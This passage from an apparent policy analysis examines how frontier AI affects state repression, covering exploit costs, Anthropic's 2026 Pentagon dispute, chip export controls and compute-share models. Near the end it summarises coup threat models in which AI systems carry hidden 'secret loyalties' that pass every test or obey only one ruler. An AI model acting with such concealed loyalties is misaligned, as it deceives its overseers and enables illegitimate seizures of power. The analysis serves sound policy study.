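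Users can't choose a vendor's priorities either. A company with hundreds of flaws to repair will usually start with those that threaten the most customers, so it may be slow to fix a flaw in a Uyghur keyboard or an old video format that matters to a police force and almost nobody else.

### What regimes could already buy

Governments were breaking into phones long before Mythos. Pegasus, spyware made by the Israeli company NSO Group, can copy messages from a phone, including those sent through encrypted apps. WhatsApp sued the company in 2019 over attacks on about 1,400 users, at least 100 of whom were journalists, human-rights defenders or other members of civil society. According to testimony at the trial in 2025, NSO's standard price for European governments between 2018 and 2020 was $7 million to hack 15 phones at the same time, or nearly $470,000 for each simultaneous target.

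Phone exploits are also expensive when sold on their own. In 2023 a Russian broker, Operation Zero, offered up to $20 million for a complete attack on an iPhone or Android phone. That sum would pay for about 119,000 runs like GPT-6.2 Astra's on Zero Energy. But Zero Energy is a company network, and an up-to-date phone is probably closer to the Elite challenges that GPT-6 Astra couldn't solve. The published tests therefore don't show what an AI-built attack on a phone would cost.

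For a regime that already buys spyware, a better model would mainly offer independence from vendors and greater scale. A vendor can refuse service, lose its exploits when the flaws they use are patched, or be sanctioned, as NSO was when the United States put it on an export blacklist in 2021. A state with its own supply of exploits avoids these problems. If hacking a phone took as much computing as the median Zero Energy run, hacking 10,000 phones would cost $1.7 million in computing.

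### Months of exclusive access

In the crude model above, the outcome depends heavily on who gets the AI first. If defenders search first using three units, and the regime then gets the same AI and uses three, the regime ends up with about one flaw. If the regime searches first, it holds 19 flaws until the defenders catch up.

Before AI searches, exploits and the flaws behind them survived for almost seven years on average, according to an estimate in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a 2017 study by the think tank RAND. The study also estimated that outsiders rediscovered about 6 percent of a stockpile in a year. Searches like Mozilla's should greatly shorten these lifetimes, because two sides using similar models will often find the same flaws. Once the defenders had also spent three units, the regime's 19 flaws would again fall to about one.

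In the meantime, though, the regime could have copied contact lists, photographs and years of messages, and a later repair wouldn't get them back. Six months would be plenty of time for this. An exclusive lead might be shorter, since GPT-5.5 caught up with Mythos Preview within weeks, but open-weight models take several months longer to catch up. AISI estimated in February that the length of hacking task a model can reliably complete was doubling every 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Newer models have exceeded that trend. At the estimated rate, a side six months ahead could complete tasks about 2.4 times as long.

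In 2026 the developers with this kind of lead were American companies, and the first outsiders to get Mythos Preview were mostly software makers. That was fortunate for dissidents. They would be worse off if a government controlled a leading AI company, because it could give the company's model to its hackers first and to software makers later or never.

A regime also has a reason to use its exploits sparingly, because every infected phone gives someone a chance to find the spyware and report the flaw it used. If experts examine one infected phone in 1,000, a regime that hacks 100 phones has a 90 percent chance of escaping notice, but one that hacks 10,000 is almost certain to be caught.

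### Whom the restricted programmes admitted

Apple and Google write the operating systems of nearly all smartphones, so giving them early access to Mythos Preview probably helped dissidents more than giving it to any human-rights group would have. Fixes to Firefox also reach people who use Tor to get around censorship, because Tor's browser is built on Firefox.

Civil-society groups were largely absent among the users. The Linux Foundation is a non-profit, and Anthropic said the June group included non-profits that maintain widely used code. But neither of Anthropic's two announcements mentions a human-rights organisation, a press-freedom group or a helpline for activists, though some could be among the unnamed members. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, a policy analysis, describes the original programme as limiting the model to a few major technology companies.

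For most of the June partners, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Signal, with more than 100 million users, would meet that threshold. Tor, with two to three million users a day, would not, and neither would most tools built for one country's opposition. Counting the people affected makes sense for protecting hospitals and banks, but it undervalues software whose few users face prison if it fails. If checking a small program thoroughly took $10,000 in credits, checking 100 of them would cost $1 million, or 1 percent of what Anthropic set aside. Their maintainers would still need help fixing the flaws.

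Since then, more people have gained access to strong models, with restrictions. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that the public version of GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 percent of disallowed hacking requests in tests designed to get round its safeguards, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Accounts that OpenAI considers higher-risk face stricter limits. These restrictions make it harder for a police force to use the public model for attacks. They may also obstruct a volunteer who wants to test the security of her own group's server, because her request looks much like an attacker's. Anthropic plans to give more organisations access for specific defensive tasks through a verification scheme, which would help groups that can prove who they are, but underground groups have good reason not to identify themselves.

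### Checking phones for spyware

Activists can already use some AI-assisted defence without a restricted model. Amnesty International's free Mobile Verification Toolkit searches a phone's records for known traces of spyware, and a language model could search the same records for anything unusual. If each phone's records came to five million tokens, a small model could screen 10,000 phones for $5,000. Sending the most suspicious 5 percent to a capable model at $10 per million tokens would add $25,000.

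Cheap checks would also protect people whose phones were never checked. If experts or software examined one infected phone in 100 instead of one in 1,000, a regime that hacked 100 phones would have only a 37 percent chance of escaping notice. Each discovery could lead to a fix for every phone that still gets updates. But the records are sensitive, so a group would need to run the small model on its own computer and have someone it trusts interpret the results.

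## Withholding frontier AI: the Pentagon dispute and chip export controls

Anthropic could keep Mythos Preview from attackers because it controlled who could send requests to the model. In 2026 the company also tried to limit what the US government did with Claude, and the government tried to limit the chips that Chinese companies could use. The reasoning behind both restrictions is that people will do less harm without the best AI. The earlier cases give some reason to doubt this for tasks of fixed size, such as transcribing calls or sorting posts.

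### Anthropic's two exceptions

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the background to the dispute. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms let the department use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive hacking, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare.

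In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the company's executives that their concerns were "understandable", but that he had many other vendors who had never raised them. He gave Anthropic three days to agree and said he would otherwise designate it a "supply chain risk", a label for suppliers that might expose the government to spying or sabotage. He also said he might invoke the Defense Production Act to force the company to supply Claude without the restrictions.

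Anthropic's chief executive refused two days later. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) pointed out that the government can already buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Each record reveals little, but powerful AI could combine them into a picture of each person's life, and do this for the whole population at once. His objection to fully autonomous weapons was more limited. He said today's models were too unreliable for such weapons and offered to help the department improve their reliability.

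A Pentagon spokesman said the military had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, according to the German broadcaster DW. But searching purchased records may be legal, in which case "all lawful uses" would let the department do what Amodei described with Claude, whether or not anybody there called it surveillance.

On February 27 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced the designation. The department cancelled its contracts, began removing Claude from its systems and barred its contractors from using Anthropic as a subcontractor. The department also required the company to keep supplying Claude for up to six months, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

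### Two courts, two rulings

Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had relied on two different laws. In California, Judge Lin ruled for the company on nearly all its claims on August 27, finding that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its criticism and denied it a fair chance to respond. By then the government had conceded that Anthropic had no backdoor into Claude once it was running on classified systems. The judge also noted that officials were still discussing how to work with Anthropic on Mythos, which is hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage.

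On September 25, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., took the opposite view of the other law, by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department reasonably feared Anthropic "might manipulate Claude’s design" to stop it performing authorised work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Katsas and Neomi Rao, who formed the majority, had signalled this at the hearing in May. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Rao called AI "a fundamental black box". The ruling lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of its systems and defence work.

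On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree, because it has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

The government's best argument, which doesn't depend on sabotage, is that officials who answer to voters should make decisions about lawful operations. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute (AFPI) says a company may turn down the military's business, but can't become part of its systems and keep "a private veto over lawful operations". This is persuasive for military operations abroad but weaker for surveillance at home, because voters can't hold officials to account for a secret programme, and the law has not caught up with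 what AI can do with purchased data.

### The contract OpenAI signed

OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon on the day Trump banned Anthropic. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (OpenAI, 2026) lists three uses the company will not allow: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. But the contract also permits "all lawful purposes". Its first version ruled out only "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, which left room for constrained monitoring.

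After criticism, the two sides added stronger language on March 2. The system must not be "intentionally used for domestic surveillance", and the department accepts that this covers deliberate tracking with purchased data. Intelligence agencies within the department, such as the NSA, would need a new agreement to use the system.

Critics were not satisfied. Tech Policy Press' *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI’s Deal with the Department of Defense* asks what "deliberate" and "intentional" mean for Americans whose records are in a large dataset that somebody searches for another reason. Transformer's *OpenAI’s Pentagon red lines are a mirage* argues that American governments have stretched the legal definition far enough to include sweeping surveillance programmes. The Intercept (2026) wrote that OpenAI's muddled explanations raised more questions about how far it would go along with the government.

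OpenAI's arrangement does have one practical advantage over Anthropic's, which is that the company has some chance of noticing a violation. OpenAI provides its models only through the cloud, runs its own safety software alongside them and keeps staff with security clearances involved. Anthropic's limits were purely contractual, and the company could neither enforce them technically nor see how the department used Claude. Microsoft could not monitor Unit 8200's archive in this way and learned about it from journalists. Outsiders still have to trust OpenAI to act on what it sees, since the work is classified.

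### What a refusal can stop

Suppose an agency bought records on all 340 million US residents and compiled a 200,000-token file on each, the length assumed for the screening in China. Reading every file with a small open-weight model at 10 cents per million tokens would cost $6.8 million. Sending the most interesting 1 percent to a capable model at $10 per million tokens would cost another $6.8 million. The total of $13.6 million is about 7 percent of the maximum value of Anthropic's agreement.

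On cost alone, one company's refusal achieves nothing, but there are other reasons it might matter.

Integration is the most concrete obstacle to replacing a withheld model. Vetting Anthropic for its security clearance took 18 months, and the Pentagon wanted to keep using Claude for up to six more months even after calling the company a risk. An agency that chose an open model would still have to install it on classified machines and connect it to its databases. Many of the strongest open models are Chinese, and *Moonshot's Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans* (Feng, 2026) describes a debate about banning them in the United States. That makes the cheapest substitute awkward for the Pentagon, though it would not be a problem for a police ministry in another country.

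Model quality also matters, but refusing to supply a better model doesn't always help the people under surveillance. Officials could run the programme with a weaker model, which would confuse more people who share a name and flag more innocent people. The refusal prevents the programme only if officials care enough about accuracy to abandon an inaccurate one.

The refusal's effect on law and public debate is easier to see. It exposed the purchased-data problem and led to a court ruling against the government. The comparison with Anthropic also gave criticism of OpenAI's deal much of its force, and that criticism led to the March amendment within days.

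Punishing Anthropic could make other companies either less or more likely to refuse Pentagon demands. If five companies could each do the work, and each independently had an 80 percent chance of refusing, all five would refuse about a third of the time. If fear of punishment lowered that chance to 50 percent, all five would refuse about 3 percent of the time. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports that Anthropic argued to the appeals court that the ruling exposes companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. On the other hand, employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in their personal capacities, filed a brief supporting Anthropic, which suggests that their employers would face some resistance if they agreed to every demand.

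### Switching models off

The US government can also withhold frontier AI from everyone else. On June 12, 2026, three days after Anthropic publicly released Claude Fable 5, the Commerce Department used export controls to force the company to withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on July 1. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) calls the arrangements that have developed around such interventions a licensing system in practice.

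For 19 days, a police force or human-rights group that relied on those models would have had to use something weaker. A closed model is much easier to take away than stored phone calls, which Unit 8200 could reportedly move within days. Dissidents who depend on a closed model are also at risk, because a foreign government can cut off their access overnight. People who had already downloaded open-weight models could keep using them.

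Losing access to a frontier model for 19 days would hardly affect a censor's filter, but it could matter a great deal to a hacking unit trying to exploit flaws before software makers fix them.

### Anthropic's case for a 12 to 24 month lead

In May 2026, while suing the Pentagon, Anthropic argued for withholding chips and models from China. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) says that authoritarian rule has always depended on human enforcers, and that powerful AI may end this dependence and allow automated repression on a far greater scale. It calls on the United States to stop chip smuggling, close China's access to foreign data centres, and prevent distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a more capable one. Anthropic thinks these measures could give America a lead of 12 to 24 months in model capability by 2028.

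Anthropic cites an estimate that Huawei, China's main maker of AI chips, will produce 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. It also cites a study that puts America's advantage at about 11 to 1 if the government tightens export controls. More compute lets a company run more experiments, which lead to better methods, and AI models increasingly help with that research. Anthropic therefore expects a lead in chips to grow into a lasting lead in AI.

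Anthropic has a commercial interest in controls on Chinese developers, because they handicap its competitors. That isn't a reason to dismiss its argument, and the company says it gave up several hundred million dollars in revenue by cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party. But the paper gives two reasons for a lead, preventing repression inside China and preserving the military and technological advantage of democracies, and the evidence for them differs.

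### How much of China's own chip output repression would take

Repression in the earlier cases used fairly little AI. Xinjiang's platform mostly seems to have applied simple rules, Russia's filters apparently run on ordinary server processors, and Iran's dress-code app relies on volunteers typing in number plates. Anthropic cites Xinjiang as its main evidence of China's intentions. Xinjiang is good evidence of those intentions, but it also shows that a regime could detain up to a million people with 2017 technology.

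China's existing chips could do much more than that. Nvidia reported shipping six million GPUs in a year, each at least as powerful as an H100, so 4 percent of them equals at least 240,000 H100s. This probably understates Huawei's output in 2026 because Nvidia's sales have grown. The table below compares this estimate with the computing power needed for the fixed-size tasks, using the same assumptions as the earlier cases and counting an A100 as a third of an H100.

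| Task for the whole of China | H100s needed | Share of one year's Huawei output |
|---|---|---|
| Reading a billion posts a day with a small model | 185 | 0.1% |
| Reading a 200,000-token file on every person once a year with a capable model | 12,000 | 5% |
| Transcribing two billion three-minute calls a day | 12,300 | 5% |
| Watching 567 million cameras, with a small detector screening first | 49,000 | 20% |
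| Watching the same cameras with no screening | 3 million | 1,250% |

The first four tasks together would take just under a third of the chips. That would hurt Chinese companies, which want the same chips for their own products, and executives at the top laboratories complain of shortages. Export controls make surveillance more expensive by making chips scarcer. But a government that regards surveillance as essential can get chips before companies do, and it only has to buy them once every few years. Of the tasks in the table, controls could block only the unscreened cameras, and a cascade gives a regime most of what it would want from those.

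Anthropic's argument is stronger on two other points. First, Anthropic says that if a Chinese company had built a model like Mythos before anyone else, the Party would have had first access to its hacking abilities. Second, nobody can yet build machines that reliably find and arrest people, so the country that first develops the necessary AI will be able to choose who else gets it. A lead of 12 to 24 months would postpone repression by machines. Suppose an authoritarian regime has a 3 percent chance of falling in any given year, and machine enforcers would make it permanent. A two-year delay gives its people about a 6 percent chance of being rid of it before the machines arrive. Over many countries and generations that is worth a lot, but it doesn't stop automated repression.

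### The November rule on rented chips

The United States both loosened and tightened its export policy in 2026. In January the Commerce Department began reviewing licence applications to sell certain advanced chips, including Nvidia's H200, to China and Macau case by case instead of refusing them by default, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*. Sales are subject to testing and safeguards against remote access.

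In November the Commerce Department closed a large gap that had let Chinese companies rent American chips in other countries without importing them. A rule that took effect on November 19 requires a licence for advanced chips that will go into a data centre providing "significant" computing power to companies based in countries under a US arms embargo, including China. It also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for qualifying American companies (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). Data centres that already provide that much computing power to companies based in embargoed countries have 90 days to get a licence or face future restrictions.

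The threshold for "significant" is 12 million units of total processing performance, the measure that American export rules use for chips. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals about 760 H100s, or 2,400 of the older A100s. It applies to a single data centre or to several that operate as one.

That is far below the tens of thousands of chips that a frontier training run may take, but it is enough for many of the tasks in the earlier cases. A data centre could stay under the threshold while processing a billion posts a day, or while transcribing a million phone calls an hour with the slowest speech model in the Israeli example, which needs 2,360 A100s. With 120 H100s, it could run a capable model on the files of the 1 percent of Chinese people that a first screen had flagged. A customer could do more by renting from several unconnected data centres.

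The rule's threshold seems to reflect its purpose. BIS (2026), the Commerce Department bureau that issued the rule, says it should protect national security and keep companies from using foreign data centres to get round restrictions on American technology. The announcement doesn't mention repression. A rule meant to stop police forces from renting computing power would need a much lower threshold, which would also cover many ordinary businesses.

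### What the rule does to Chinese developers

Early reports suggest that the controls will slow Chinese companies. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites unnamed people who say that Moonshot, a leading Chinese developer, expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all access to foreign computing power. Z.AI had planned to release its next flagship model in November, but American companies' defences against distillation have delayed it, and the new rule could push it into 2027.

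The people who made these forecasts have a stake in how the rule is perceived, and the rule was a week old at the time. Z.AI says GLM-5.4, which it released that week, performs as well as models three or four times its size. Chinese companies have worked around shortages before. *White House* (Stan, 2026) reports that a White House official accused Moonshot in July of using banned Nvidia chips and distilling American models to build its Kimi K3, though Nvidia's chief executive disagreed. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that researchers saw no evidence of distillation.

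Even if Moonshot's forecast is right, the effect on a police ministry would be small. If a company releases a model every six months, its newest model is three months old on average. With a release every 12 months, the average age is six months. The ministry's model would therefore be about three months older on average, which matters little for sorting messages. The controls would cause the same delay for a dissident who runs an open-weight model at home, because Chinese companies make many of the best ones.

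### Why the leader stays ahead as costs fall

An AI capability can spread widely while the companies with the most compute stay ahead, according to *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) by Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown. As chips and methods improve, more people can afford to train a model of a given ability, which they call the "access effect". The same improvements let everyone do more with their existing budget, which they call the "performance effect". The companies with the most compute use that gain to reach new abilities first. Heim's point that any given capability gets easier to obtain is therefore compatible with Anthropic's hope for a lasting lead.

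A short formula connects this to Anthropic's numbers. If the leader has $R$ times as much compute as a follower, and the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of $k$ each year, the follower reaches the leader's present ability after

$$\text{lag in years} = \frac{\ln R}{\ln k}$$

With $R$ at 11 and costs falling by a factor of 5 to 10 each year, the lag is 12 to 18 months, within Anthropic's range. If only software improved, at about threefold a year, the lag would be 26 months. These rates come from the price of running models, and training costs may fall at a different rate.

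Open models' measured lag behind the frontier is shorter, about four to seven months. At a fivefold annual fall, that lag implies an $R$ of 1.7 to 2.6. Chinese developers, who make many of those models, therefore perform as if they had about half the leaders' compute. Smuggled chips, foreign data centres, distillation and good research could each explain some of the difference, but nobody outside the companies can say how much each contributes. If Anthropic is right that the first three explain most of it, blocking them would roughly triple the lag.

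### Lock-in and coups

*AGI and Lock-in* by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman (2022) gives the most systematic argument that a regime could become permanent. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do essentially all the work that people can. Rulers die, their successors want different things, and officials interpret their instructions in new ways. An institution run by AGI could avoid these changes by storing an exact copy of its goals, correcting errors in the copy, and consulting preserved AI systems about what the goals were supposed to mean. AI workers that shared the goals would replace people who might rebel. The three think such an institution could last for millions of years or longer.

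They argue that this is technically feasible, but do not claim it is likely, provided the institution is safe from outside attack, for instance because it controls most of the world's economic and military power. On this view, a regime that has replaced its officials and soldiers with machines is still vulnerable if another country has better machines, a threat that a monopoly on frontier AI would remove.

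*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought, deals with how a small group might take power in the first place, including in a democracy. It describes three routes:

- Singular loyalties. A head of state replaces soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only him, so that no one is left to refuse an illegal order.
- Secret loyalties. The people who build an AI system make it serve them while it passes every test, and it acts for them after the army has deployed it.
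- Exclusive access. A few people in a company or government use far better AI than anyone else has, to plan, hack, persuade and design weapons.

The Pentagon dispute involves all three concerns. A contract for "all lawful uses" removes one point at which somebody could refuse, which is the worry about singular loyalties. Judge Katsas's fear that Anthropic might manipulate Claude is a version of the worry about secret loyalties. It would be reasonable for any supplier whose models nobody can inspect, but the judge in California found no evidence for it in Anthropic's case. Davidson and his co-authors recommend auditing for hidden loyalties and buying AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. Excluding one of the few frontier companies works against the second recommendation by reducing the number of suppliers.

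### A democratic lead and accountability at home

In Anthropic's scenario for a good 2028, democracies set the rules because their companies have the best models. Critics of the Pentagon deals reply that owning the best models doesn't make a government accountable for how it uses them. Transformer's complaint about elastic definitions of lawful surveillance applies to the same government that would hold the lead, and Judge Lin found that this government unlawfully punished a company for criticising it. According to the court's order, Amodei has called for a "hard line against AI abuses within democracies".

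The earlier cases support the critics. Unit 8200 answers to an elected government, and a sheriff's deputy in Texas used Flock's cameras to search nationwide for a woman over a suspected abortion. Courts, journalists and elections sometimes correct such abuses in democracies, as when San Diego voted to switch off its cameras, but a lead over China does not strengthen these checks.

The coup argument goes further, because a large national lead makes exclusive access more valuable to whoever controls the models at home. A president or company founder who kept the best American model to himself would face no one with comparable AI if it were two years ahead of everyone else's, but he would at least have a foreign rival if China were six months behind. This is a reason to spread access within the leading country, among courts, legislators, state governments and independent companies, but not to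 let China catch up, since two unaccountable powers with equal AI would do little to protect the people living under either of them.

### A model of compute shares

A simple model shows how a monopoly on compute affects the two kinds of task. Suppose the world has 50 million chips as powerful as an H100, the generous guess used for code-breaking, and a regime holds a share $s$ of them. The first four tasks in the table for China need about 73,500 of these chips. A regime with more than 0.15 percent of the world's compute can do all four, so cutting its share from 90 percent to 1 percent would not stop it.

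In a contest, the regime's chance of winning depends on how its share compares with its opponents' share. A formula that economists use for contests gives the chance as

$$P = \frac{s^m}{s^m + (1-s)^m}$$

where $m$ measures how strongly an advantage in compute decides the outcome. At $m = 1$ the chance equals the share. At $m = 2$ the larger side wins more often than its share suggests. The last column gives the chance of winning ten contests in a row at $m = 2$, because a regime that wants to be permanent can't afford to lose one.

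| Regime's share of compute | Fixed-size tasks | One contest, $m=1$ | One contest, $m=2$ | Ten in a row, $m=2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | All done | 1% | 0.01% | About 0 |
| 50% | All done | 50% | 50% | 0.1% |
| 90% | All done | 90% | 98.8% | 88% |
| 99% | All done | 99% | 99.99% | 99.9% |

A regime with nine tenths of the world's compute can listen to its people no better than one with half, but it is far more likely to survive ten challenges from opponents who also have compute. Staying in power therefore requires a very large share if opponents have compute and are willing to use it. Most dissidents have almost no compute, so the opponents in this model are foreign states, rival factions, and software makers defending millions of phones.

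The model is too crude for cases like that of the software makers. In the earlier example of searching for flaws, a defender who had already searched thoroughly lost almost nothing to an attacker with ten times the budget. A monopoly on compute is worth less wherever defenders can act before attackers do.

### If AI speeds up AI research

In the model, both sides' software improves equally fast. Anthropic thinks the side with more compute will improve its software faster, because that side's AI systems will do more of the research.

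Suppose that a rival's software becomes three times as efficient each year, and that the leader's research runs faster by the fourth root of its advantage in effective compute (chips multiplied by software efficiency). The fourth root is an invented number that allows for steeply diminishing returns. If the advantage is $R$, the leader's software improves by a factor of $3^{R^{1/4}}$ a year. With nine times the rival's effective compute, the leader does research 1.7 times as fast, and its software becomes 6.7 times as efficient in the first year. Its advantage grows to 20 to 1, which speeds up its research again.

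| Leader's share of chips | Advantage today | After three years, equal research speed | After three years, AI speeds up research | The same, but the rival can copy software six months later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 1.2 to 1 | 1.2 to 1 | 1.5 to 1 | 1.5 to 1 |
| 90% | 9 to 1 | 9 to 1 | 540 to 1 | About 30 to 1 |

Over three years, feedback barely changes a nearly equal race but turns a large lead into a near-monopoly. Copying greatly changes the 90 percent case, which explains why Anthropic worries so much about distillation and why keeping methods secret would matter more than it does now. The result also depends on the fourth root. If the difficulty of finding new ideas rises fast enough, or if research has to wait for experiments that faster AI can't shorten, the leader slows down and the gap grows much less.

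In every version of the model, the rival's software still improves threefold every year. A losing regime could therefore screen messages and cameras with less computing power each year, even as it fell hopelessly behind in hacking and weapons. The leader could change that only by using its advantage to interfere, perhaps by breaking into the surveillance system or giving the population tools the regime couldn't block.

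### Whether a frontier monopoly mainly stops rivals

China could read its people's posts, transcribe their calls and watch their cameras with part of the chips it makes in one year. Better models would make fewer mistakes, but some regimes hardly care about mistakes. A monopoly on frontier AI adds the ability to stay ahead of others who have AI, whether foreign armies, companies or a faction in the same government.

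There are two good objections. The first is that breaking into phones is repression in its most direct form, and whoever has the best hacking model first can read messages that encryption would otherwise protect. The quality of the model matters immediately in this case, and the victims are dissidents with almost no computing power. The second is that some tasks are out of reach only because no model can do them yet. An autonomous machine that makes arrests would give a regime an ability it can't buy today at any price. Until that ability becomes cheaper, control of frontier models determines who can repress people without relying on the loyalty of soldiers.

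The claim is right about surveillance, censorship and picking out suspects, but wrong about hacking. It is right about machine enforcers only after the technology has spread, which Anthropic estimates might take one to two years. Export controls are a reasonable way to preserve that delay and to limit what a hostile state can do to other countries. They do little to help people whose government already records their calls, who would gain more from phones that still receive software updates.

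Repression and stopping rivals are also harder to tell apart when the ruler's most dangerous rivals are at home. An officer who refuses to fire, a company that won't remove its safeguards and a judge who rules against the government are all obstacles to entrenchment, and none of them has much compute. A ruler who could replace or ignore them could make his power very hard to challenge without a monopoly over foreign countries, though he would need one to be sure that nobody abroad could take that power away.
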